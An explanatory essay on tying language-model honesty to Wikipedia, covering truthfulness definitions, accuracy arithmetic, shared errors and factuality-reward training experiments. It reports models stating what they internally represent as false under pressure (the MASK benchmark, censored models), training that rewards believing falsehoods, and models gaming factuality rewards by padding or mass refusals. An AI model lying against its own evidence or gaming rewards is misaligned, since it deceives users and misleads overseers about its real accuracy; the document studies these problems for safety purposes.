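# Tying AI honesty to a trusted corpus: what models inherit from its editors

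## What it means to tie a model's honesty to a trusted corpus

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state falsehoods as fluently as truths. One remedy, called anchoring, is to train, prompt or grade a model so that its factual statements agree with a body of text that people already trust. This text is the corpus, which could be all articles of the English Wikipedia on a given date. Anchoring gives a developer a written standard that software can apply to millions of answers, but it also makes the model's accuracy depend on the editors of the corpus, meaning all the volunteers, administrators, paid staff and automated tools that decide what it contains.

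### One wrong date

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how Wikipedia can contradict itself with an example from its table of the dukes of Châtellerault. The table wrongly dated the creation of the title to 1492. François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born that year, but he received the duchy in 1515. The example comes from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that researchers use to test fact-checking software.

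Suppose a developer rewards a model for agreeing with Wikipedia, using a program that checks its answers against this table. When a user asks what year the title began, the model is rewarded for answering 1492 but not 1515, so training makes it more likely to answer 1492. The error in the table is real, but the training run is hypothetical, and Semnani and colleagues report no model trained this way.

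Whether such a model has lied, made a mistake or done exactly what its developer wanted depends on the standard one applies. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards governing what AI systems assert, gave formal definitions of three properties. Corpus fidelity, which means saying what the corpus says whether or not it is true or believed, fits the same pattern. For every statement S:

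- Truthful: the system states S ⇒ S is true
- Honest: the system states S ⇒ the system believes S
- Undeluded: the system believes S ⇒ S is true
- Faithful to the corpus: the system states S ⇒ the corpus contains S

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. A system that is faithful to a corpus must also be truthful if everything in the corpus is true. That condition depends on the corpus, in this case Wikipedia, so improving the model cannot guarantee it.

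Evans and colleagues took no strong position on how to ascribe beliefs to an AI system, but they expected a good method to identify beliefs that predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. For a model, then, honesty means stating what its internal evidence supports, such as what it has absorbed about Châtellerault from the rest of its training text.

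Any one or two of the three standards can hold while the rest fail. The year 1505 in the table below stands for any half-remembered wrong date.

| Internal evidence favours | Model answers | Truthful? | Honest? | Faithful to the Wikipedia table? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1515 | 1492 | No | No | Yes |
| 1492 | 1515 | Yes | No | No |
| 1505 | 1505 | No | Yes | No |
| 1515 | 1515 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1492 | 1492 | No | Yes | Yes |

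A model that has good evidence for 1515 but answers 1492, the corpus's incorrect date, to get the reward is faithful to the corpus but neither truthful nor honest. A model can also be truthful by accident, if its evidence favours 1492 but it repeats 1515 because the user mentioned that year. With a correct entry, a model could be truthful and faithful without being honest, by repeating the entry when its own evidence contradicts it.

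The two models that answer 1492 receive the same reward, although one speaks against its internal evidence and the other does not. A developer might try to fix this by also penalizing statements that conflict with the model's internal evidence. On the Châtellerault question, a model could then answer and score well on both counts only if its internal evidence shifted to favor 1492. Evans and colleagues called the general hazard "strategic delusion", in which training that rewards both honesty and a false statement rewards believing the falsehood. Silence would also satisfy both demands. As they point out, a system that believes nothing and states nothing meets all of their definitions, so any workable standard must also require informative answers.

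"Truthful AI" favours truthfulness over honesty as a public standard, partly because an outside judge can compare a statement with the world without looking inside the machine. Since nobody knows all the truths, it proposes a more practical target, avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The Châtellerault error shows how much this target differs from corpus fidelity. Other material in Wikipedia contradicts the table, so a model with access to the whole encyclopedia could have noticed the conflict, and its answer of 1492 looks negligent. A model with access only to the table could reasonably be excused, but a reward for matching the table treats both models the same.

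Even the instruction to agree with Wikipedia is ambiguous when its pages disagree. Semnani and colleagues observe that fact-checking software typically assumes the corpus is consistent and may stop searching once it finds one supporting passage. If two pages conflict, the verdict then depends on which one the software finds.

### Four places for a corpus

A corpus can serve as the standard at four points in building and using a model. It can be part of the training text from which the model learns to predict words, and the model can then repeat the dates the corpus gives. It can be a store of passages that software searches when a user asks a question, adding what it finds to the model's input (retrieval-augmented generation). It can be the reference for a training reward, called a factuality reward, that rises as an automatic checker finds more support in the corpus for the model's output.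 It can also supply the answer key that evaluators use to mark a finished model right or wrong.

These uses often overlap, which can hide mistakes. If the same table is used for both the reward and the test, the answer 1492 is rewarded in training and marked correct in the test, so the model appears to the developer to have become more accurate.

They also differ in how easily a reader can trace an answer, and this difference has come up in court. On October 29, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, asked for permission to file a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Foundation argued that training on copied text was probably fair use, meaning copying that US law allows without permission, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web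 retrieval is not fair use*). On that view, a chatbot that retrieves a Wikipedia passage would have to follow the site's licence and credit it, and a reader could follow the credit back to the faulty table. A date learned in training usually comes without a credit. Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs on November 6 but had not yet taken up the fair-use question (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

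### How Wikipedia decides what to print

Volunteers write Wikipedia. Almost anyone can edit most of its articles without giving a name, and the change normally appears at once. The software keeps every earlier version in a public history, so editors can undo, or "revert", an edit in a few seconds. Reverts are the main defence against vandalism, which means edits intended to damage or falsify a page. When an article attracts repeated trouble, administrators (experienced volunteers with extra powers) can protect it by restricting editing to established accounts or, in severe cases, to themselves. Most checking therefore happens after publication, which is why the Châtellerault table could appear without anyone's approval and would stay wrong until somebody noticed.

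Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires all content to be verifiable. Editors who add or restore material must show that it is by citing a reliable published source that directly supports it. Anyone may remove material that needs a citation and lacks one, and editors should immediately remove contentious, poorly sourced claims about living people.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to define its threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by Wikipedia contributors, explains that under the old wording a reliable source had to have published the material already, and editors could not add their own views merely because they believed them correct. The essay, which has no official force, argues that content must also fit the known facts. Either way, the rule resembles corpus fidelity more than honesty, because by design it sets aside what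 the individual editor believes and requires agreement with the published literature. A model anchored to Wikipedia is thus two steps removed from the facts. The literature may have a date wrong, or an editor may have miscopied a correct one, and the model inherits the error in both cases.

Each language edition of Wikipedia also has its own articles and its own community of editors, who settle many rules for themselves. The editions can differ widely in how they treat AI-written text. *The Challenge of Generative AI*, a brochure published in March 2026 by Wikimedia Deutschland, the movement's German association, reports that editors of the German edition voted by 208 to 108 in February for a complete ban on text that language models have generated or edited. They may still use AI tools to detect errors, and machine translation if a person checks it carefully. On the Korean edition, a tool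 that helps editors translate and draft articles with AI has been in use since April 2025 and is popular. Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, reports that Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to give it a direct role in editing. Wales conceded that newer models fabricate less, but said the problem remained "very, very bad". A developer who anchors a model to Wikipedia is in practice choosing one or more language editions, along with the rules their editors have set.

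The developer has usually chosen a date as well. Articles change constantly, which makes them awkward to train on and experiments hard to repeat, so developers and researchers download a snapshot, a dated copy of the whole corpus, also known as a dump. Semnani and colleagues built their dataset on the snapshot of November 1, 2024 for this reason. A snapshot preserves the text as it was when copied. If an editor corrects the date in the Châtellerault table a day later, the snapshot still has the old date, and a model trained on it keeps that date until somebody retrains it.

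Wikimedia Enterprise offers large customers fresher copies of Wikipedia. Its *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists a downloadable file for each language that is refreshed every hour, a stream of updates as they happen, and a lookup service that returns the latest version of an article. These services help most with retrieval, because the software can fetch the corrected page the next time someone asks.

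### Why developers choose it, and how much rests on it

Wikimedia Deutschland lists practical reasons why Wikipedia appeals to AI companies. Its articles are clearly structured, with links, citations and context. They exist in more than 300 languages, are moderated by people, and are free. The licence also helps, because it permits reuse if the user gives credit and keeps the material under the same terms. Few other texts cover so much and have a visible system for correcting errors. For a developer who needs a reference that covers both medieval titles and chemistry, the realistic alternatives are narrower, more expensive or less well organised.

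In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service for large users, named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners, alongside Google and several smaller firms. It said Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles and nearly 15 billion views a month, and called it one of the highest-quality datasets for training language models, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. Wikimedia Deutschland describes ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as largely trained on Wikipedia data, which is hard to accept as a claim about volume, since such models train on far more text than any encyclopedia holds. The partnerships are better evidence that AI companies depend on Wikipedia, because these companies made formal arrangements for text they could copy for free, presumably to get it current and in a convenient form.

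The Wikimedia Foundation's draft annual plan for 2026–27 estimates that about 5 billion people consume Wikipedia content that others have reused, while about 1.5 billion read it on Wikipedia's own sites each month. The larger number is rough. The Foundation took 90% of the world's 5.5 billion internet users, reasoning that most people use search engines and that Google, which often displays Wikipedia material, has about 90% of the search market. We can infer little from it about how many people get their facts from Wikipedia through a chatbot, but it suggests that an error like the one about Châtellerault may reach many people who never open the article, where they could edit it.

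This matters for the corpus because its editors come from its readers. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026), in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper commissioned by the Swiss Wikimedia association, describe an older cycle in which editors wrote articles, Google sent readers to them, and some of those readers became editors or donors. They report that the share of Wikipedia's human traffic coming from search engines fell from 48% to 36% between 2022 and 2025. They point out that AI systems use Wikimedia's projects both as training data and as a verified reference, so a decline in the projects would also lower the quality of the systems. The Foundation counts only roughly 273,000 editors across all languages, about one for every 5,500 readers, and its plan acknowledges that the most active administrators and other trusted volunteers are not being replaced fast enough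 for Wikipedia to thrive in the long run.

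## The argument that anchoring moves trust to the editors

A model trained to match Wikipedia inherits its errors, as with the Châtellerault date. Anyone who trusts the model is therefore also trusting Wikipedia's editors, usually without knowing it. Anchoring may still make the model far more accurate, but the objection is that this accuracy comes from people the developer does not control. Simple arithmetic shows how accurate such a model can get.

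### A ceiling on accuracy

Let *a* be the share of relevant corpus statements that are true, *f* the chance that the model follows the corpus when it answers, and *m* its accuracy when it does not. Its overall accuracy is then:

accuracy = *fa* + (1 − *f*)*m*

"Relevant" here means relevant to what users ask. An encyclopedia could be excellent on chemistry and poor on minor duchies, so *a* depends on which questions they ask.

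In an invented example, the corpus is right on 95% of questions (*a*), and the model is right 80% of the time when it departs from the corpus (*m*). If the model follows the corpus half the time, it is right on 87.5% of questions. Better training might raise *f* to 90%, which brings accuracy to 93.5%, and perfect training brings it to 95%. After that, only correcting the corpus can raise accuracy further. If the model were instead right 97% of the time when it departs from the corpus, perfect training would lower its accuracy to 95%.

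A perfect corpus would not guarantee perfect answers either. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) describe a model trained on two true sentences, "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat". The model may still assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat". That sentence is not in the corpus, so any error in it belongs to *m*.

The formula also assumes that the model is as likely to follow a false statement in the corpus as a true one. A model that disagreed with the corpus only where the corpus was wrong could do better than *a*, but a reward for agreement penalises those disagreements too.

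### When the model and the corpus disagree

Deferring to the corpus changes the score only where the two disagree. Suppose they disagree on *d* claims in every hundred, that exactly one of them is right each time, and that the model is right in a share *q* of these disputes. Deferring corrects (1 − *q*)*d* errors and introduces *qd* new ones, so the score changes by:

(1 − *q*)*d* − *qd* = *d*(1 − 2*q*)

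The table works this out for four disagreements per hundred claims. The numbers are illustrative.

| Share of disputes the model wins (*q*) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 | −1.6 |

Deferring to the corpus improves accuracy if the corpus is right more often than the model in the cases where they disagree. It makes no difference to accuracy when both are wrong, as when a model answers 1505 and the Châtellerault table has 1492.

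Deferring also throws information away. Suppose the model and the corpus agree on the other 96 claims, and 94 of those are true. With *q* at 0.25, the model is right about 95 claims before deferring and 97 after. Investigating the four disputes and settling each one correctly would bring the total to 98. The disagreements are a short list of claims worth checking, and rewarding agreement trains the model to stop producing that list.

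There is some reason to expect *q* to rise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the most advanced models hallucinate, or make things up, less than they used to. If the corpus has not improved at the same rate, the model should be right in more of the remaining disputes. But a developer cannot tell from a lower hallucination rate whether the model or the corpus is right in any particular dispute. Someone has to check the disputed claims against outside evidence, as audits comparing models with Wikipedia have tried to do.

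Evans and colleagues described the general problem of judging a system that understands a topic better than its judges. If the judges penalise claims they cannot verify, users lose the benefit of the system's knowledge. If they accept such claims, the system can lie freely. A corpus reward settles this in advance by penalising every claim that contradicts the corpus. That is reasonable for a weak model but does more harm as the model gets stronger.

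### Chosen errors

A 99% accuracy rate doesn't show whether the remaining 1% comes from honest mistakes or tampering. Honest mistakes, such as a miscopied date, may cluster in neglected articles, but nobody aims them at the claims that matter most, as a tamperer can.

A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 statements. If false, 990 of them would each do one unit of harm, and the other ten, perhaps drug doses, would each do 100. With ten errors, *a* is 99% wherever they fall, but they would do about 20 units of harm on average if scattered at random and 1,000 if placed on the doses.

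A deliberate error can be more dangerous when it comes from a source with a good record. Weidinger and colleagues argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people are more likely to rely on it heavily. They did not measure this, and a model that was wrong half the time would still harm anyone who trusted it. But the point applies to anchoring, since a respected encyclopedia behind the answers gives people another reason to stop checking them.

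Evans and colleagues proposed that evaluators look for a system's worst falsehoods as well as measuring its average performance, partly by searching for questions that it answers badly. This would help with errors the editors planted only if the evaluators checked answers against a source other than the corpus. If they relied on the same corpus, they would mark those errors correct.

### Shared errors

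People often check a doubtful answer by asking someone else. If five models each get 5% of questions wrong, independently of one another, a majority of them will be wrong on only about 0.12% of questions. If all five instead repeat a corpus that is wrong on 5% of questions, the majority will also be wrong on 5%, and the models will agree on every wrong answer.

Researchers call this kind of uniformity algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 finding that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because the failures coincide. Wikipedia could likewise be a sensible anchor for any one AI company but a poor choice if all of them used it.

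Models already make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models overlapped more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. The paper suggests that overlapping training data may be one cause, along with similar methods of training on human feedback and similar architecture.

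*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent forecasters. Its experiments placed ten copies of a model in a prediction market, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.68. The usual formula for the equivalent number is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *N* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation, which gives 10/7.12, or about 1.4. The ten copies together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. If every model repeated the same corpus errors and made no others, the correlation would be 1 and ten models would be equivalent to one.

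Two leading contributors to this research have since questioned how to measure monoculture. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) pointed out that models may fail together because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so they could not tell a hard question from a blind spot that all the models shared. OpenAI's models, for example, seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, and the correlation appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models.

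This leaves it unclear how many of the errors models share today come from shared text, and none of these studies isolates the effect of Wikipedia. That uncertainty matters less for anchoring, because if two developers successfully train their models to repeat the same false sentence, we know why the models share the error.

A shared source also makes grading unreliable. Kim and colleagues had some models grade others, and the graders inflated weaker models' scores by accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. They also could not credit a better model for being right where they were wrong. Using a corpus as an answer key likewise means accepting answers that repeat its errors and rejecting answers that correct them. Evans and colleagues hoped that the biases of AI evaluators from different developers would largely cancel out, but they assumed that the evaluators were independent.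 Anchoring them all to one corpus would undermine that independence.

### Saying what the model represents as false

Accuracy scores also don't measure whether a model's statements match its internal evidence. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested this on 30 models with 1,500 examples. They asked each model about a fact in neutral terms, repeating the question to see whether it had a stable belief. They also gave it a task that pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie when its statement contradicted its belief. Among the ten models whose rates they listed, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest.

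These models are now old, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* still describes strategic dishonesty as an observed problem in recent systems. The pressure in MASK also came from the task, not from a training reward. In a closer parallel, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to follow an official line often state falsehoods on topics where they sometimes answer correctly, and can classify their own answers as false. Training a model to agree with an encyclopedia or a censor's line can teach it to contradict what it has learned elsewhere, though the two sources are very different.

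Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that strategic delusion, where training rewards a model for believing a falsehood, arises only because Evans and colleagues define honesty too weakly, as saying what one believes. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues instead hold that an honest act gives the other person good reason to trust the speaker to cooperate. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat so that he can pass a flat-earth society's lie detector test. He says what he believes, but his statement is part of a deception he planned, and an honest person would not have taken the pill.

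This works for an agent that deludes itself. In anchoring, the developer chooses the training, so the model is more like someone who was given the pill. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also hold that honesty applies only to systems that are appropriate to treat as persons, and that we should describe a mere tool as reliable or unreliable instead. If a language model is a tool, we have to ask how reliable its corpus is, and that depends on its editors.

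Their account does suggest a better answer. They hold that an honest speaker asserts something only if they have adequate evidence for it and the listener, knowing that evidence and considering the stakes, would rely on it. A model with good evidence for 1515 could meet this standard by answering that Wikipedia's table gives 1492 but other sources point to 1515. That answer reports the corpus accurately without endorsing its mistake. A reward that only checks for agreement with the table gives no credit for mentioning the other sources, and might penalise it.

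### Who sets the standard

Evans and colleagues accepted that any institution judging the truthfulness of AI would make mistakes, and that some people would try to control it. They described how political capture could outlast the people responsible. A political actor appoints sympathetic judges, who make biased rulings. Later judges follow those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the earlier judges certified as truthful. Evans and colleagues had regulators and certifiers in mind, but a corpus used as both training reward and answer key can entrench an error in a similar way.

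Their remedies included publishing the reasons for decisions and treating many rulings as provisional. Judges should ultimately rely on outside evidence rather than precedent. An AI system should also be free to contradict the official view, provided it says it is doing so. A plain reward for corpus fidelity includes none of these remedies unless the developer adds them.

They were less sure how many institutions there should be. Having several makes it harder for one group to control everything, but also gives it more targets. If each of five bodies had a hypothetical, independent 10% chance of being captured, there would be a 0.001% chance that all five were captured, but a 41% chance that at least one was. In the online discussion of the paper by Evans and colleagues, one commenter worried that competing bodies would split the internet into rival regimes of censorship and propaganda. A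 reply suggested making the standards optional and letting people choose among evaluators. That would let users leave a captured standard, but also pick one that flatters their existing views.

Evans and colleagues also suggested decentralised evaluation, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia, because a large, scattered and often anonymous group is hard to capture. This protection depends on having many editors, and organised groups have taken control of smaller language editions of Wikipedia. Evans and colleagues also valued Wikipedia's ability to absorb new information quickly, which a developer gives up by anchoring to a snapshot.

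Joe Collman raised a more basic objection in a 2022 reply, *Truthfulness standards and credibility*. A standard may aim at truth, but it can only require credibility in the eyes of the certifier. Developers will then optimise for credibility, which can differ from truth. In the accuracy formula, a developer can show that *f* has risen without anyone learning whether *a* is high enough.

### Trust has to rest somewhere

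A defender of anchoring can reply that every model depends on somebody's judgement, and that moving trust to the editors is the purpose of anchoring. Weidinger and colleagues observed that machine learning typically defines "ground truth" by reference to some set of data. A developer who gives up Wikipedia will turn to paid raters, textbooks or the open web, all of which also have errors. Evans and colleagues noted that retrieving facts from trusted sources shifts much of the problem to building reliable sources, and thought this might be a helpful way to divide the problem.

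This is a good answer to anyone who wants a model that depends on nobody, but it does not show that one group of editors should have the final word. Weidinger and colleagues warned that a corpus favours some perspectives over others, and that a model may present a majority opinion as fact. Some true accounts survive mainly in speech or in languages with little published text, and they are hard to include in Wikipedia because it requires published sources.

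Defenders can also cite the results of training models simply to imitate the web. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues thought larger models did worse because they were better at learning from human text, including its mistakes.

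Lin and colleagues designed the questions to catch models out and dropped some that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the 58% doesn't measure everyday accuracy. Their test also had its own anchor, since they likened their standard of truth to that of Wikipedia or scientific articles and used Wikipedia pages among the sources for their reference answers. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of those answers, although Lin and colleagues suspected that the outside researchers were mistaken in some cases.

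The trend has since reversed. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators reported, in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, that the most capable models now often scored highest and that the best one they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. They credited part of the improvement to the training that models receive after learning to imitate web text. But *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple classifier using six surface features could often tell TruthfulQA's right answers from its wrong ones, so a model might also score well without knowing the facts.

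In 2021 the realistic alternative to a trusted corpus was a model that repeated superstitions. Developers now train models to be truthful in other ways, so the alternative has a higher *m*. Anchoring therefore improves accuracy less than it would have in 2021, and it reduces accuracy more where the corpus is wrong.

The best argument for trusting Wikipedia's editors is that anyone can inspect their work. The public history shows when an edit changed a date and which account made it, whereas a company's instructions to its paid raters are often private. But a public history helps only if somebody checks it, and the Châtellerault table was wrong even though everyone could see its history. A suspicious user also has to know that the date came from Wikipedia, and models usually don't name the source of an answer they learned in training.

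## Training experiments: what models gain from a reference corpus

A factuality reward makes a model more likely to state whatever the reference text supports, even when a user later asks a question without supplying that text. Experiments published since 2025 have measured the gains from such rewards and found that little of the improvement is new knowledge.

### How a factuality reward works

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For the question about when the dukedom of Châtellerault began, one round might go like this:

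1. The model writes eight answers. Three give 1492 and five give 1515.
2. Search software looks through the corpus for relevant passages and finds the faulty table.
3. A checker, usually a second language model, compares each answer with the passages. It scores 1492 as 1 and 1515 as 0.
4. The training software makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The three designs described below all turn scores into updates with a method called group relative policy optimization. It gives each answer an "advantage", which sets the direction and size of the adjustment:

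advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Here the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each 1492 gets about +1.29 and each 1515 about −0.77. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

If all eight answers had been 1515, all would have scored 0, every advantage would have been 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Li and Ng (2025) prove in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that, under an all-or-nothing reward, a model that is certain of a wrong answer gets no push away from it. For the same reason, a model that is certain of a right answer gets no push away from it when the corpus contradicts it. On any one question, then, an error in the corpus does the most damage to a model that is already unsure.

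The second step introduces the corpus. In the third, the checker receives only the question, the answer and a few passages, so it cannot assess whether the passages are true, what the search missed, or which date the model's internal evidence supports.

A search that misses evidence can make a true claim look false. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined VeriScore, a widely used checker that splits an answer into claims and searches for support for each. Two of them labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed with each other, they upheld 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Like the checker, they judged claims only against the retrieved evidence, so their audit could not detect errors in that evidence.

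### Three designs from 2025

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used the open web as their reference. They took real requests that people had made to OpenAI's models and used Google Search to find and save up to ten web pages for each. A checker compared the model's whole answer with the eight most relevant passages. The answer scored 1 if the checker found no contradiction and 0 if it found any, so an answer with one wrong date scored the same as an answer with ten. Claims that the passages neither supported nor contradicted did not lower the score. They called this score the binary retrieval-augmented reward and tested it on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters.

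In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. The reference corpus was the English Wikipedia snapshot of November 1, 2023. A checker split the working into atomic facts, short statements that can be checked separately, and the model received a score equal to the share that Wikipedia supported. It also gained 2 points for a correct final answer and 1 for declining to answer, and lost 1 for a wrong answer. Another point depended on the format.

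Li and Ng's NeurIPS paper, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, also used Wikipedia, but only the passages supplied with 2,000 questions from the existing collections HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Their checker gave each sentence of the model's reasoning +1 if it followed from the passages, −1 if it contradicted them and 0 otherwise. Training then made supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely, whether or not the answer as a whole succeeded. They applied this step-wise reward to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and to Llama-3.1-8B.

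The designs treat "I don't know" very differently. In the table, *p* is the chance that an answer passes, and the figures exclude points for format and reasoning steps.

| Design | Reference text | Average reward for answering | Reward for declining | Answering pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | Web pages | *p* | 1 | Never, on the reward alone |
| KnowRL | Wikipedia snapshot | 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 | 1 | *p* is above 2/3 |
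| Step-wise reward | Wikipedia passages | *p* | 0 | Always |

Under the binary reward, the model keeps answering only because training penalizes it for drifting from its original behavior. When Chen and colleagues set that penalty too low, the model wrote short, uninformative answers that were hard to fault.

### Fewer wrong answers, few new right ones

With the penalty set properly, the binary reward cut errors sharply. On PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% when it was free to decline. It declined 55.2% of the questions and answered about 18% correctly, slightly fewer than the 20% or so before training. When it had to answer every question, it was right on 20.6%, against 20.2% before. The model knew no more than it had before training, but it had become much better at declining questions it would have answered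 wrongly.

Longer answers changed in the same way. The average biography went from 30 claims to 13.6, with about 16 fewer false claims and almost as many correct ones (8.6, down from 8.8). Across two tests of long answers, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% after training with VeriScore as the reward and 60.9% after fine-tuning the model on its own most factual answers.

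KnowRL's gains depend even more on declining to answer. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, KnowRL reduced the wrong answers of the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 78% to 57.7%, while the share of questions it declined rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave five right answers both before and after training. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 23 right answers but increased wrong answers to 83.3%.

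A poorly chosen score can make a model look more knowledgeable when it is only declining more questions. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions and found that it declined 93% of them. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, yet its reported accuracy rose from 2% to 5.7% because that measure counts only the questions it answered.

Declining to answer still has value, since "I don't know" is far better than a confident error when the question is about a drug dose. But a developer who wants a model that knows more needs to look at the number of right answers, which hardly changed in these two designs.

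The step-wise reward gives no credit for declining, and Li and Ng measured different things. When they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with it, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy on HaluEval, where the model picks the correct one of two answers, rose from 48% to 83%. The step-wise reward also worked better than training on final answers alone. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) retrained four models with the step-wise reward, including one that Li and Ng had used, and average accuracy over five question sets rose by only 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points.

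### How much the corpus contributes

All these rewards mix several signals, so an overall improvement does not show that the reference text caused it. KnowRL tested the signals separately, and the Wikipedia reward did not clearly help. With a reward for format alone, the model answered 74% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. Adding the Wikipedia reward raised this to 80.7%, while adding points for right answers and refusals instead lowered it to 60.7%. Using all three rewards gave 57.7%, but the difference between 60.7% and 57.7% is small enough to be chance on 300 questions. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the Wikipedia reward to the other two raised wrong answers from 41% to 58.3%.

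Most of KnowRL's reduction in errors therefore seems to come from rewarding the model for declining. Turning that reward into a penalty brought wrong answers back up to 78.7%. The Wikipedia reward did appear to help with reasoning. Adding it to the format reward raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 39.4% to 47.5%.

Fan and colleagues found better evidence that a corpus can help a model answer correctly. Their method, CorVer, picks out the subject and object of each sentence the model writes and counts how often they appear close together in a fixed Wikipedia snapshot, so it doesn't need a checker that reads passages. The model loses 0.2 points if the pair never appears together, loses 0.1 if it appears one to four times, and gains 0.1 if it appears 20 or more times. The model also gains points for right final answers but none for refusing. They trained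 six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every model improved on all five question sets, with average gains ranging from 4.6 to 11.3 points. When they removed the Wikipedia counts from the smallest model's training, its accuracy on TriviaQA dropped from 66.2% to 59.6%.

Fan and colleagues conjecture that counting names helps a model select and connect facts it has already learned, which would also explain why the two largest models were among those that improved most.

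The counts are a rough guide to truth, however. In a hand check of 700 sentences, 81% of those whose pair appeared at least 20 times were correct, compared with 24% of those whose pair never appeared. The method also ignores how the subject and object are related, so "François received Châtellerault" and "François lost Châtellerault" would get the same count. A single mistaken table entry has little influence on such a reward, but a mistake that many articles repeat can still be rewarded.

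The least encouraging results come from Amatya and colleagues, who trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of five factuality methods, including KnowRL. No method substantially improved on the model without that training in their shared tests. One apparent gain came from a method that had shortened the model's answers to a word or so. They used smaller training budgets than the original researchers, in one case about a tenth the size, and ran each method only once, so the methods might do better at full scale. They did not test the binary or step-wise rewards.

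Some models also padded their answers. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1 because what it wrote was mostly true. The formula divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims, and it doesn't measure whether the claims answer the question.

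### Effects on general skills

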